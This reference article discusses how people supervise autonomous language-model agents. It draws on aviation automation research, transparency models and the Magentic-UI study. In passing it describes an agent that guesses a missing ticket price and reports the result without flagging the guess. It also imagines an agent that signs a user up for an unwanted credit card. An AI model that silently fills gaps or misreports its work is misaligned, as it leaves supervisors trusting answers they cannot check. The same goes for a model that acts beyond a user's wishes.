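# Feedback and coordination between people and autonomous software agents

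## Software agents, their supervisors and what passes between them

A software agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each action itself. The supervisor is the person who gives the agent its task and is responsible for the result, whether an engineer in a control room or someone planning a family outing. Because the agent works on its own much of the time, the supervisor needs a way to follow and correct its work. Feedback is any information the agent gives its supervisor about its state, actions, reasons, plans and results. Psychologists and engineers first studied supervision and feedback in automated factories and aircraft. Both have become everyday concerns with agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

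### One task from request to answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a task given to people trying out Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research program in which an agent operates a web browser and runs code while a person watches and can step in. In the task, a parent asks the agent how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family expects to visit four times in a year.

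If a daily ticket costs *a* for an adult, *y* for the five-year-old and *t* for the two-year-old, and the passes cost *P* in all, the saving is 4(2*a* + *y* + *t*) − *P*. The calculation is simple, but the four prices are hard to find. The aquarium's ticket prices vary by day and depend on whether the buyer ticks a box on the ticket page for Washington State residents. An agent that cannot find the youth price may estimate it, and may take its figures from a website other than the aquarium's. The parent mentioned none of this in her request, and probably did not know about it.

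The program determines what the parent can see and change before the answer arrives. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in which the agent first judges whether the request is clear. If it is not, the agent asks a question, such as whether the family lives in Washington. Once the request seems clear enough, the agent writes a plan as a series of steps in ordinary English. The parent can edit the steps on the screen or type a message that changes them, for instance to say that only the aquarium's own prices will do. The agent starts work only after she accepts the plan. This stage, in which the supervisor reviews and edits the plan before the agent carries it out, is called co-planning.

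While the agent works, one half of the screen lists its actions in words and the other half shows its browser live. Each step of the plan has its own banner, which folds shut when the step is finished to save space. The program also stores screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching one. A parent watching at the right moment would see the agent skip the residency box. She could pause the run and type a correction, or take control of the browser, tick the box herself and hand control back. The agent can also interrupt her, but Mozannar and colleagues wanted it to do so as little as possible. They instructed it to ask the user only for clarification or help, and only after other attempts had failed.

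If the parent had asked the agent to buy the passes, it would have stopped and asked her permission before paying. A pause to ask permission for a particular action is called an action approval, and Magentic-UI uses it only for actions that the user cannot reverse. Comparing prices involves no such action, so the parent does not have to look at the screen between accepting the plan and receiving the answer, even though the agent makes every choice that could spoil the answer during that time.

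At the end the agent gives a final answer in text. The parent can open the folded steps and read them, or ask a follow-up question. If she asks which day's price the agent used, it can reply at once from what it has already found. If she asks for the figure at resident prices, it has to go back to the website, and the program begins a new round of planning. Other interfaces offer less. In *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on how people check web agents' answers, the standard conversational interface shows the final response and links to the pages the agent visited.

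### Supervising and doing

The parent could have made the comparison without an agent by opening the ticket page, picking a date, noticing the residency box and typing the prices into a calculator. The website and the calculator are tools that act only on command. In a 1994 article quoted by Elon University, the MIT computer scientist Pattie Maes called this way of working "direct manipulation". Users must start every task and monitor every event themselves. *Interface agents*, a research review, quotes her account of the alternative, in which person and agent both start conversations, watch for events and carry out tasks.

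Direct manipulation is laborious, but someone who does a task herself learns its state as she goes. The parent at the ticket page knows about the residency box because she had to decide whether to tick it. When she supervises an agent, she learns of the box only if the agent's feedback includes it. She has delegated the task, which means she has handed it over with its goal and limits but kept responsibility for the outcome, including any money lost on the wrong tickets.

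In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that for people and automated systems to work together, designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning.

Observability is how well a supervisor can tell what an agent is doing and how that relates to the state of the task. The parent learns very little from a message that the agent is "browsing", and much more if she can see that it has found the adult price and is still looking for the youth price.

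Directability is how much she can change what the agent is doing without stopping it or taking over the whole task. She uses it when she tells the agent mid-run to use resident prices, but not when she closes the program and does the sum by hand.

Christoffersen and Woods counted seeing what an agent would do next as part of observability. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which presents a method for designing robots that work alongside people, treated it as a separate quality, predictability. An agent is predictable to the degree that a supervisor can tell what it will do next, and so can rely on its actions when she plans her own. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) had already made mutual predictability a condition of coordination. The distinction is useful because an agent can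 have one quality without the other. The parent can see in the live browser view what the agent is doing now, but not what it will do if it cannot find the youth price. The plan shows which step comes next, but she cannot use it to check whether the last step went wrong.

### How much to show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use "trace" for the record an agent shows its supervisor, which consists of the planned steps, the actions and the reasons for them, summaries, references and screenshots. For the aquarium task, a complete trace would cover every page the agent opened and every click it made. Reading it could easily take the parent longer than looking up the prices.

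If the agent tells her only the amount saved, she can either believe it or work it out again, which would mean the agent had spared her no effort. If she believes it and the agent's estimate of the youth price was three dollars too low, the saving will be twelve dollars too low, and she will have no way to tell. Accepting an agent's work when it is wrong is called overreliance. Twelve dollars matters little, but the same thing can happen with a business's accounts or a change to its software.

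Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that a summary of an agent's process, though an obvious compromise, can hide errors in how the agent carried it out. A line such as "collected ticket prices" would read the same whether the agent had found the youth price or made it up. Drill-down, the move from a summary to the detailed evidence beneath it, helps a supervisor who already suspects a problem more than one who sees no reason to look. Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and they advise designers to aim for sufficient observability, predictability and directability rather than the maximum. This is sound advice, but it doesn't establish how much is sufficient for a parent with a ticket question or a programmer running five agents at once.

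### From control rooms to language models

In supervisory control, an approach associated with the engineer Thomas Sheridan, people assign tasks to machines and then monitor their performance. Chemical plants and aircraft worked this way well before software agents existed, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified problems there that still affect the field. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove them, but leave them whatever tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operators must then watch that the automatic system is working, and take over or call someone more experienced when it is not.

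Automation makes it harder both to monitor a process and to take it over. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas one who has lately only monitored it may make it oscillate around the target. Knowledge of the plant also fades, since people readily recall only what they often use. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at the moment. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but an operator called to a sudden fault doesn't have that time. Yet handling a fault takes more than average skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

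Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because it is used precisely for deciding faster and taking more into account than the operator can. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge argued that if people are to monitor the details, the computer must decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even when another way would be technically more efficient.

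Bainbridge's paper draws on industrial plants and flight decks, and its argument applies only partly to the aquarium example. A fault in a nuclear reactor can leave an operator only a few seconds to respond, while the parent can check her answer after dinner. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they were not rushed. The parent can also do the comparison herself, so checking it is tedious but possible. A programmer who supervises a coding agent and seldom writes code any more is much closer to Bainbridge's operator, because the errors that reach him are the ones the agent could not handle, and he is losing the practice that would help him find them.

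In the 1990s researchers began to imagine agents for ordinary computer users. In another passage that Elon University reproduces, Maes predicted that the computer would become an "intelligent, active and personalized collaborator". *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 article in *Scientific American*, described agents as personal secretaries that would show their state through animated faces and body language instead of text and graphs. Norman (1997), in *How Might People Interact with Agents*, was more skeptical. He considered factory control and automatic flight the closest precursors of these agents, and he thought their record was poor. He expected people to want every action reported at first, then to find complete reports annoying once they trusted the agent. He also doubted that anyone yet had a satisfactory way to instruct an agent. The proposals at the time were to let the agent learn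 by watching its user, have the user demonstrate the task, or give users a simple programming language.

Language models removed much of that last obstacle, since the parent can now type her request as she would to a friend. By 2025 companies were offering agents that operate a browser or a whole computer, such as OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, agents that write and edit code, such as GitHub Copilot and Devin, and research agents that read hundreds of web pages and deliver a report. Mozannar and colleagues say these agents' tasks take from a few minutes to a few hours. They say the agents differ from earlier AI models because their work is long and complex and their actions can have irreversible effects in the world. But a request in ordinary language leaves a lot unsaid, and the agent fills the gaps with its own choices, as it does with the residency box.

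### Where the evidence comes from

The oldest evidence on what supervisors need comes from field studies of pilots with automated cockpits and from investigations of software outages. It concerns experienced people and real consequences, and it is the best guide to which failures occur in practice. But nobody can rerun an outage with a better display to see whether the display would have prevented it. Experimenters can do something close to that in a simulator. They vary agent transparency, the human-factors term for how much an agent reveals of its actions, reasoning and expected results, and compare how well people perform. However, these experiments use simplified tasks, and often an agent that only follows a script.

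Experiments with language-model agents have the advantage of testing the systems that people now supervise. Many are small, and a session may last only an hour and use questions with a single right answer. Such sessions are better for testing whether people catch an error than for predicting what they will do in everyday work. For that, researchers can use usage records and the accounts of people who supervise agents at work. These sources can reveal habits that take months to form, but they seldom show whether the work that people accepted was correct.

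## What theory says a supervisor needs to see, understand and change

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, accepted analyses like Bainbridge's account of operators losing their skills, but blamed poor design rather than too much automation. He argued that automatic equipment worked well in normal conditions but gave people too little feedback about how it was working, so they noticed problems late and were unprepared for them. Later theories try to specify what better feedback would contain and what a supervisor should be able to do with it.

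### The autopilot and the first officer

A pilot flying by hand compares what the aircraft is doing with what she wants it to do, corrects the difference and looks again. If she has to hold the wheel further and further to the right to fly level, she knows that something is pulling the aircraft to the left. An autopilot makes the same comparisons and corrections without her, so while it can compensate, she sees an aircraft flying level. When it no longer can, she has to work out what is wrong just when her workload is highest.

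Norman took his examples from aviation, which he considered the best documented of all industrial settings. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they regained control.

Another crew had better luck, according to their captain's 1987 report to NASA's incident reporting system. The second officer was feeding all three engines from one fuel tank when he saw the level dropping in another. He told the captain, who sent him into the cabin to look at the wing. While he was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, the load was about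 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been correcting for it.

Norman asked his readers to imagine two captains. One hands control to an autopilot, and the other to a first officer who flies manually. From her own point of view, each captain has automated the flying. But the first officer, unlike the autopilot, would probably mention that he was having to correct more and more, and ask why. His remark could help even if he didn't know the cause. In the fuel incident, the second officer couldn't explain his gauge reading, but mentioning it was enough to make the captain look around.

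A further case was meant to separate the effects of automation from those of poor communication. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod because its captain had become incapacitated, perhaps by a heart attack. The first officer told the captain that they were too low and got no reply, but this did not alarm him because the captain, who was also president of the airline and had just hired him, hardly ever replied. Automation played no part in the accident. The captain was in the role of an autopilot, and the first officer lost track of his condition because he did not answer.

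These examples are well chosen, but they don't test the argument. The two captains are imaginary, and the Cape Cod crash fits the comparison poorly because it shows that human colleagues can be as uninformative as machines. Norman's ideal is an experienced crew whose members talk as they work. He hoped to study the comparison formally, and in the meantime he took part in an informal simulator replay of the fuel leak. The second officer failed to notice the turned wheel, even though he had read the incident report.

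Norman considered automation of intermediate intelligence the worst case, and thought designers should make automation either less intelligent or more so. A person using equipment that can do little stays informed because she does most of the work herself, while equipment that could handle every possible situation would need no supervisor and no feedback. The autopilots in his examples fell between the two. They could take over the flying and hide a growing fault for a long time, but they could not deal with every fault or detect that the amount of correction had become unusual.

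Making automation more intelligent is hard. Norman acknowledged that any competent programmer could write a warning for excessive use of the rudder or for fuel disappearing from the wrong tank. But the next fault will involve some other system. A general solution would require a machine that monitors its own monitoring and can infer what its control settings imply. Designers also have little reason to attempt this, because the equipment does its job without giving people feedback, and the designers' task looks complete as soon as the aircraft flies level.

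Language-model agents can comment in ordinary English, which no autopilot of 1989 could do. It is less clear that they can tell when a comment is needed. An agent that cannot find the youth price at the Seattle Aquarium and guesses it is doing something like what the autopilot did when it compensated, because the task continues and the parent sees nothing unusual.

### When data becomes feedback

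In all of Norman's cases the information was available. The autopilot moved the real control wheel, and anybody in the cockpit could have seen it turn. This is why adding more data to a display may not help.

Christoffersen and Woods observed that when people and machines together perform badly, investigators usually blame human error. In their view, many such systems work only because people are resourceful enough to make up for machines that communicate poorly. They therefore called for observability and directability. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) had already defined observability by the mental work a person must do to get meaning out of the available data. Data is available if it exists somewhere in some form, but it becomes observable only when its arrangement helps a particular person, with particular goals and expectations,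 see what matters at that moment.

Woods and Sarter proposed judging a display by whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. By this standard, the small labels that showed the autopilot's mode on the flight decks of the time were very poor. One pilot told them that he could always miss a mode change unless he stared at the labels. Telling pilots to look harder generally didn't solve the problem.

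They wanted new displays to have three qualities:

- Feedback should be transition-oriented, which means that it should draw attention to events and changes. A label that reads the same before and after an important change leaves the pilot to remember what it used to be.
- Feedback should be future-oriented. Displays mostly gave the current configuration, when pilots also needed to know what should happen next, and when.
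- Feedback should be pattern-based, so that a pilot can pick up something abnormal at a glance, without reading each value and combining them in her head.

Their model was the moving map, which shows the aircraft's position and its route ahead in one picture, so pilots can see when the aircraft has made a wrong turn. They admitted that an equivalent for climbs and descents would be much harder to design.

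The same three ideas apply to the aquarium task. The agent could show events that matter to the parent, such as its move from the aquarium's own site to someone else's. It could also say what it will do in the future, for example that it will estimate the youth price if two more pages do not list it. To show a pattern, it could put the four prices side by side with the source and date of each, so that the parent would notice at once if one had no source. A running list of clicks contains most of this information, but she would have to search for it.

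Alarms are the usual substitute, but Norman thought them inadequate, as did Woods and Sarter. An alarm typically sounds when one value crosses a threshold, so it interrupts people needlessly if the threshold is too low and comes too late if it is too high. A tone that sounded whenever the autopilot adjusted the aircraft's trim would make normal operation seem like trouble. The crew needs to know when the autopilot is having difficulty or is near the end of its range. Woods and Sarter favored feedback that grows stronger in stages as this happens. They also warned against adding a separate signal for every past accident, because each new signal makes the others harder to notice.

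### Actions, reasons and expectations

Woods and Sarter described the form that feedback should take. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a way to sort its content. Their 2014 report, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*, builds on the work of the engineer Mica Endsley, who divided a person's awareness of a situation into perceiving its elements, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen. Chen and colleagues asked what an agent would have to reveal to support each of these, and arrived at three levels of transparency:

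1. The agent's goal, its current state and actions, and its plan.
2. The agent's reasoning, including the conditions and constraints it took into account in choosing that plan.
3. The outcome the agent expects, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain its information and predictions are.

In the leaking aircraft, the crew would learn at the first level that the autopilot was holding the wheel to the right. At the second, they would learn that it was doing this to keep the wings level against a growing imbalance, and at the third, that it would no longer be able to compensate if the imbalance kept growing. None of this requires anyone to have diagnosed the leak. Similarly, the parent could learn that the agent is comparing prices, that it chose a weekend rate because she mentioned family visits, and that it is unsure whether a resident discount applies.

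The model has been influential partly because experimenters can add one level at a time and measure the effect. However, it only classifies content and does not specify when to show each item or how prominently. A screen might contain all three levels and still fail Woods and Sarter's test if the supervisor has no reason to look at the relevant line. The third level also depends on the agent's ability to judge its own uncertainty. If an agent is confident but wrong, displaying its confidence makes the supervisor more likely to accept the error.

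### What partners owe each other

All these proposals concern information that goes from the machine to the person. People who work together also keep track of what their partners know and intend. Klein and colleagues examined cooperation among people and found that participants in joint activity must agree to work together, be able to predict one another, be able to direct one another, and maintain common ground.

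They called the agreement a Basic Compact. It is usually unspoken, and it commits people to shared goals even when they have to set aside an immediate aim of their own. It also requires anyone about to drop out to give notice. Drivers on a road have such a compact. Someone rushing a passenger to the hospital may have good reason to break the rules, and switches on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers that they can no longer predict what the car will do.

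Common ground is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that participants share. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, developed the idea from the work of Herbert Clark, who studied how people use language together. Common ground is easy to lose, as Klein and colleagues saw at an Army exercise when a critical event appeared on a large display. Even though the whole staff shared the display, the brigade commander could not tell whether one of his officers had noticed the event, so he called the officer to make sure.

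For software agents, this means feedback has to run in both directions. An agent should show its status, its intentions and when it is nearing its limits. It should also take account of what the supervisor has noticed and what she is busy with, and be able to renegotiate the goal when circumstances change. If the aquarium no longer sells the pass the parent asked about, an agent that compares a different pass has changed the task and needs to tell her before it continues.

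Klein and colleagues pointed out that an agent that adapts to its user may become harder to predict, and the user may then hesitate to adapt to the agent. One of their remedies is to let people set policies, explicit limits on what an agent may do. A supervisor can change a policy during the work without rewriting the agent's code, and she can predict the agent's behavior more reliably wherever a policy applies.

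Coordination also takes time and energy, because each party has to signal, monitor the other and check that the other has understood. Under the compact, each partner is expected to keep the other's effort low. Klein and colleagues wanted agents to conform to operators' needs, not the reverse.

Unlike a person, an agent can't feel ashamed or lose its job for breaking a compact. Klein and colleagues thought that no automation then existing or on the horizon could enter fully into such an agreement, but that future agents might take part as a young child or a novice does. Their ten challenges are research goals drawn from teams of people, and the paper includes no measurements of how much each would improve work with a machine.

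### Working out who depends on whom

A designer cannot tell which signals a particular supervisor needs from a list that applies to all joint activity. Coactive design is meant to identify those signals from the structure of the task. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, lists the existing approaches to cooperation between people and machines, including supervisory control, adjustable autonomy and several schemes for allocating functions. Most of these are ways to decide which party should do what, or how much freedom the machine should have. Coactive design starts instead from interdependence, the ways the parties rely on each other while they work.

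Some dependence is unavoidable. A robot that cannot recognize a valve needs a person to point it out. Other dependence is optional but useful, as when someone who could manage alone does better because a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Schemes that only divide up the work tend to leave out the optional kind, because each party appears able to do its share without help.

The 2014 *Coactive Design* paper turns this into a procedure. The designer breaks the task into parts and lists the abilities each part requires. For each part, she judges whether the party doing it can complete it reliably, can complete it with some risk of failure, can only contribute, or cannot do it at all. She then judges whether the other party could make the work more reliable or efficient, or must help for it to succeed. Wherever help is necessary or useful, she asks what each party would have to observe,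 predict and direct to make that help possible. The answers become the interface requirements.

In the aquarium task, an agent with a calculator can do the arithmetic reliably without the parent's help, so the interface need not show the multiplication. The agent can also read the ticket page but may make mistakes, and the parent can make these less likely because she knows where the family lives. She therefore needs to see that residency matters and be able to tell the agent where they live. Buying the passes requires her authorization, so the agent must predict that it will need her and stop before buying them.

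This is the most practical of the theories so far, because it gives a reason for leaving things out of the interface as well as for putting them in. Its weakness is that the designer must know the task beforehand and judge the machine's abilities correctly, which is feasible for a robot built to turn valves. The designer of a general web agent cannot foresee every request, such as a question about aquarium tickets, or list the abilities each one will need. Either the agent has to do some of this analysis when the request arrives, or the designer has to settle for an interface that suits most tasks.

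### Giving instructions

Woods and Sarter noted that supervisors who can see a machine's reasoning but cannot direct it may be able to say what is wrong, yet can fix it only by taking over by hand. They compared this to working with a colleague who offers only "either you do it or I'll do it". Either the machine works without using what the person knows, or the person takes over a deteriorating situation and loses the machine's help. They thought a supervisor should sometimes be able to control one part of a problem in detail, and at other times to make only a broad correction to work in progress.

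Supervisors give much of this direction when they first hand over the task. *Delegating to Software Agents* (Milewski and Lewis, 1997) draws on research into how managers delegate to people. Managers often hesitate to delegate, even when they are overloaded, because they have to explain the task, decide how far to trust the other person and find a way to check the work. Doing it themselves can seem quicker. Supervisors face the same difficulties with a software agent. On this view, a request such as the parent's begins an exchange in which the two parties settle what the task is, what limits apply and when the agent should report back.

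Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, proposed a way to make that exchange brief. They modeled it on a sports team's playbook. The coach can call a play in a few words because the players have all learned it, and each player adjusts the details to what happens on the field. The coach can also call a play with a change.

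In a software version, the person and the machine share a structured description of each play, which sets out the task, its subtasks and the alternative ways of doing them. Someone in charge of several drones might call a play for watching a road and leave everything else to the software. Or she might specify which drone goes first, forbid flights over a village, require a pass at dusk, or give speed priority over fuel. The software works out whatever she leaves open. If no plan can satisfy all her instructions, it reports this so that she can relax one of them.

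Miller and Parasuraman saw a trade-off in how much a supervisor specifies. For a given level of performance, leaving more of the planning to the automation reduces her workload but makes her less certain what it will do. She can't adjust this balance in a system with a fixed level of automation. A playbook lets her decide how much to specify for each task, depending on how busy she is and how much the details matter.

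The approach also makes the automation more predictable, since it chooses only from methods the supervisor knows. But somebody has to write the plays, and they are least useful when an event fits none of them. A language-model agent has no fixed set of plays. The plan the Magentic-UI agent writes for the aquarium task resembles a play in that the parent can accept it whole or change individual steps. But she has never seen it before, so she has to read it to know what it involves, whereas a coach can call a play in a few words because the team has practiced it.

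### New difficulties with language models

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), researchers at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, took up these questions for agents built on language models. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, they list twelve problems in establishing common ground between a user and an agent. They use "common ground" in a limited, operational sense and do not suggest that agents understand things as people do.

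Five of the problems concern what the user needs to learn from the agent: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether it has caused side effects, and whether it has achieved the goal. Three more concern what the agent needs to learn from the user, namely the goal, the preferences to respect along the way, and what to do differently next time. The last four, which affect communication in both directions, are how to help users verify the agent's behavior, how to keep that behavior consistent, how much detail to give, and which past interactions to take into account.

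Knowing what an agent can do is surprisingly hard. Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to plot features from a public dataset about leaves, and it plotted simulated data instead. A user might reasonably have expected the real figures because ChatGPT could browse the web, but the part of the system that ran code had no internet access. A simple list of abilities would have misled the user, who also needed to know the conditions under which each was available.

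An agent's abilities can also seem to change from one attempt to the next. Bansal and colleagues described an agent that proves the same theorem twice but checks its proof with a theorem prover only the second time, which leaves it unclear to the user whether the agent can prove theorems reliably. A supervisor of older automation could learn the machine's rules, however complicated, and expect them to stay the same, but experience with a language-model agent is a weaker guide to what it will do next.

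People can easily state a goal in ordinary language, but an agent can easily misread it. When Bansal and colleagues asked for recent papers citing an earlier one, Microsoft's Copilot returned links to the earlier paper itself. ChatGPT found two papers, although a few hundred had cited the earlier one. Preferences are even harder to convey because people seldom think to state them. A user who wants a cheap flight may not say that she doesn't want a new credit card, and an agent might sign her up for one to get a better fare. Corrections can also introduce new errors. In another example from Bansal and colleagues, an agent fixes how a program handles names with special characters but breaks the sorting by date.

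The credit card and the broken sorting are imagined cases, and the list comes from its authors' experience of building agents and from earlier research. They did not measure how often each problem occurs or claim that the list was complete. The list mainly adds to the older theories by including problems at the start and end of a task. Pilots learn in training what their autopilot is for, and they can see whether the aircraft has leveled off. Someone using a general agent may be unsure beforehand whether it can do the job and afterwards whether it has done it.

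Pilots in Woods and Sarter's studies asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?", which fall between those two ends. The table lists the supervisor's questions in the order they tend to arise, with the feedback that would answer each one and the control that the answer makes possible.

| The supervisor's question | Feedback that answers it | Control that follows |
|---|---|---|
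| What can it do? | The tools, data and permissions the agent has, and the conditions under which each works | Decide whether to delegate; set limits |
| What is it doing? | The current goal and step, recent changes, and any sign that the agent is having difficulty | Pause it; correct the step; supply a missing fact |
| Why is it doing that? | The reasons for the choice, the constraints it considered and the assumptions it made | Correct an assumption; change a priority |
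| What will it do next? | The coming steps, the expected result with its uncertainty, and what the agent will do if a step fails | Edit the plan; require or forbid a step; refuse permission |
| How do I change it? | Which parts of the work are still open to change, and how the agent has understood the correction | Redirect one part while the rest continues |
| Did it work, and what else changed? | The result with its sources, and a list of side effects | Accept, reject or undo the work; give advice for next time |

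A supervisor will rarely need every row. In the aquarium task, most of the risk lies in the agent's assumptions. For an agent that deletes old files, the row about what comes next matters most, because an explanation after the deletion would not restore the files.

### Two objections

Pattie Maes would have considered much of this table irrelevant. In her 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, she argued that computer users were growing in number, had less training, and had more tasks and information to handle. They would fall behind if they had to start and monitor every task themselves. An agent that needs just as much attention doesn't solve that problem, and people who hire a good assistant don't expect to understand every decision the assistant makes.

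Maes also addressed the worry about blind trust. Her electronic mail agent monitored how its user handled messages, predicted what the user would do with each new one, and calculated its confidence in the prediction. The user set two confidence thresholds. The agent did nothing below the lower one, suggested an action between the two, and acted alone above the higher one. Users could therefore see the agent's suggestions for some time before letting it act, and adjust the thresholds as they learned how good it was. Detailed feedback in this scheme helps build trust, and most of it can be dropped once users have learned to trust the agent.

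Researchers who study automation reply that a good record is what leads people to stop watching. Norman's autopilots had performed well for years. Klein and colleagues rejected the advice to make automation that people barely notice, because people need a working model of the machine as a participant. Maes's thresholds also protect the user only if the agent's confidence falls when a case is unusual, and Norman found that kind of self-assessment missing. Maes's argument still holds for mail, where sorting mistakes are frequent enough to reveal what the agent does badly and easy enough to correct. It is weaker for work in which errors are rare, serious or hard to see.

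The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman opposed Maes's view in a public debate in 1997, which a magazine published as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. He argued that people want to feel in control of their computers and responsible for what they accomplish with them, so interfaces should be comprehensible and predictable, and every action should have a visible effect that the user can reverse. He thought that agents that adapt and act on their own undermine these qualities. He also argued that good visual displays could meet much of the need Maes described, because people can scan a lot of information quickly when they can filter it with a few sliders and see the result at once.

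Maes replied that agents complemented direct manipulation. People would use them for tasks they could not or did not want to do themselves, and the agents would need good interfaces of their own. The two sides came close to agreeing on a two-layer design, in which automated processes work beneath an interface that the user can see and control.

Shneiderman later extended his objection to the language of teams, arguing in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and a 2022 book of nearly the same name that computers are not teammates, because people are responsible for what is done with them. He thought the word also encourages designers to imitate human partners instead of using what machines do differently, such as searching huge databases or reading many sensors at once. He preferred the terms "supertools" and "control centers". He also denied that more automation must mean less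 human control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still previews the picture and decides when to take it.

Woods and Sarter wanted automation to be a team player, but they also quoted a joke that defines an agent as a program with an interface so obscure that the user must think of it as a quirky but powerful person. If a supervisor has to guess how an agent will behave, as she might with a moody person, the design may simply be bad.

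Defenders of the team metaphor can reply that they never proposed equality. Klein and colleagues compared future agents to novices, and coactive design uses the idea of a teammate mainly to draw attention to mutual dependence. Shneiderman is right that responsibility stays with the supervisor, but the metaphor affects who has to notice trouble. The designer of a tool can assume that its user will inspect it, while the designer of a team player has to make the machine signal when something is going wrong, as the 747's crew needed the autopilot to do, whatever it was called.

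Direct control also requires an interface built for the task. If a page had sliders for dates, ages and residency, the parent could compare the aquarium's prices herself in a minute and would have little use for an agent. She uses an agent because no one has built that page, and people now give agents most other odd tasks for the same reason.

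## Why both too much and too little detail defeat delegation

People delegate a job to save time and effort, but reading an agent's feedback takes some of both. Suppose a shop owner has an agent match a month's payments to her invoices, a job that takes her an hour by hand. How much of the agent's feedback is worth reading depends on how long it takes to read, how many errors it lets her catch, and how much a missed error would cost her.

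### What one delegated job costs

The following cost model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Delegating pays when

*S* + *M* + *p*[*qR* + (1 − *q*)*L*] < *T*

where

- *S* is the time to specify the task,
- *M* is the time to follow the agent's work and check it,
- *p* is the chance that the agent makes an error,
- *q* is the chance that the supervisor catches the error,
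- *R* is the time to repair an error she catches,
- *L* is the loss from an error she misses, converted into minutes, and
- *T* is the time to do the job herself.

The owner incurs *S* and *M* on every job. If there is an error, she also incurs *R* or *L*, depending on whether she catches it.

Let *T* be 60 minutes, *S* 5 minutes, *p* 0.2 and *R* 15 minutes. The agent could report to her in three ways. A bare answer lists the unpaid invoices. She reads it in two minutes and catches 10 percent of errors. A full log shows every record the agent opened and every comparison it made. She reads it in 45 minutes and catches 60 percent. An organized summary puts the doubtful matches first, gives the source of each and lets her open the underlying records. She reads it in ten minutes and catches 70 percent.

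| What the owner gets | *M* | *q* | Total if a missed error costs 120 minutes | Total if a missed error costs 600 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 2 | 0.1 | 28.9 | 115.3 |
| Full log | 45 | 0.6 | 61.4 | 99.8 |
| Organized summary with drill-down | 10 | 0.7 | 24.3 | 53.1 |
| No agent; she does the job herself | – | – | 60 | 60 |

For example, the total for the bare answer with a loss of 120 minutes is 5 + 2 + 0.2 × (0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 120), or 28.9 minutes.

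If a missed error wastes two hours, the bare answer is a reasonable choice, and the full log takes slightly longer than doing the job by hand. If it wastes ten hours, the bare answer is the worst option, and only the organized summary is faster than doing the job by hand. With these numbers, the full log is never the best choice. It is faster than an hour of manual work only if a missed error wastes less than about 100 minutes, and in that range the bare answer saves far more time.

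Extra detail is worth reading when it saves more time than it takes to read. By the same formula, raising the chance of catching an error by Δ*q* saves *p* × Δ*q* × (*L* − *R*) minutes on average. Reading the full log instead of the bare answer raises *q* by 0.5 and takes 43 more minutes. The average saving is 10.5 minutes if *L* is 120, which is less than the added reading time, and 58.5 minutes if *L* is 600, which is more.

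More detail always raises *M* for a reader, but it raises *q* only while she keeps reading. If the owner skims the log for ten minutes and catches 20 percent of errors, her total at the lower loss is 34.8 minutes, which is worse than with the bare answer.

The example's most generous assumption is that she catches 70 percent of errors when she reads the summary. This requires a designer, or the agent, to know which matches are doubtful. If the summary leaves out the bad match and she catches only one error in ten, the ten minutes of reading are mostly wasted and her total rises to 36.9 minutes. Experiments on checking agents' work have found that reading times and detection rates vary a good deal with the task.

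The model leaves out the owner's own errors. If she makes a mistake she doesn't notice in one of every ten such jobs, and each mistake loses her 600 minutes, doing the work herself takes 120 minutes on average, and even the bare answer is slightly better. The model also leaves out lost practice. If she stops matching invoices, *T* will rise over the years and *q* will probably fall, as Bainbridge's account of plant operators suggests. Finally, the model ignores the time she wastes on false alarms and treats an interrupted minute as equal to a quiet one.

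### Why people stop checking

*q* depends on how hard the supervisor decides to look, although in the model it looks like a fixed property of the feedback. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that overreliance results from people weighing the effort of checking against what they would gain by it, though not necessarily consciously. Earlier experiments had found that people accepted wrong AI answers about as often with an explanation as without one, and some researchers blamed cognitive bias or misplaced trust. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, an explanation gives people no new reason to check if checking it takes about as much effort as doing the task.

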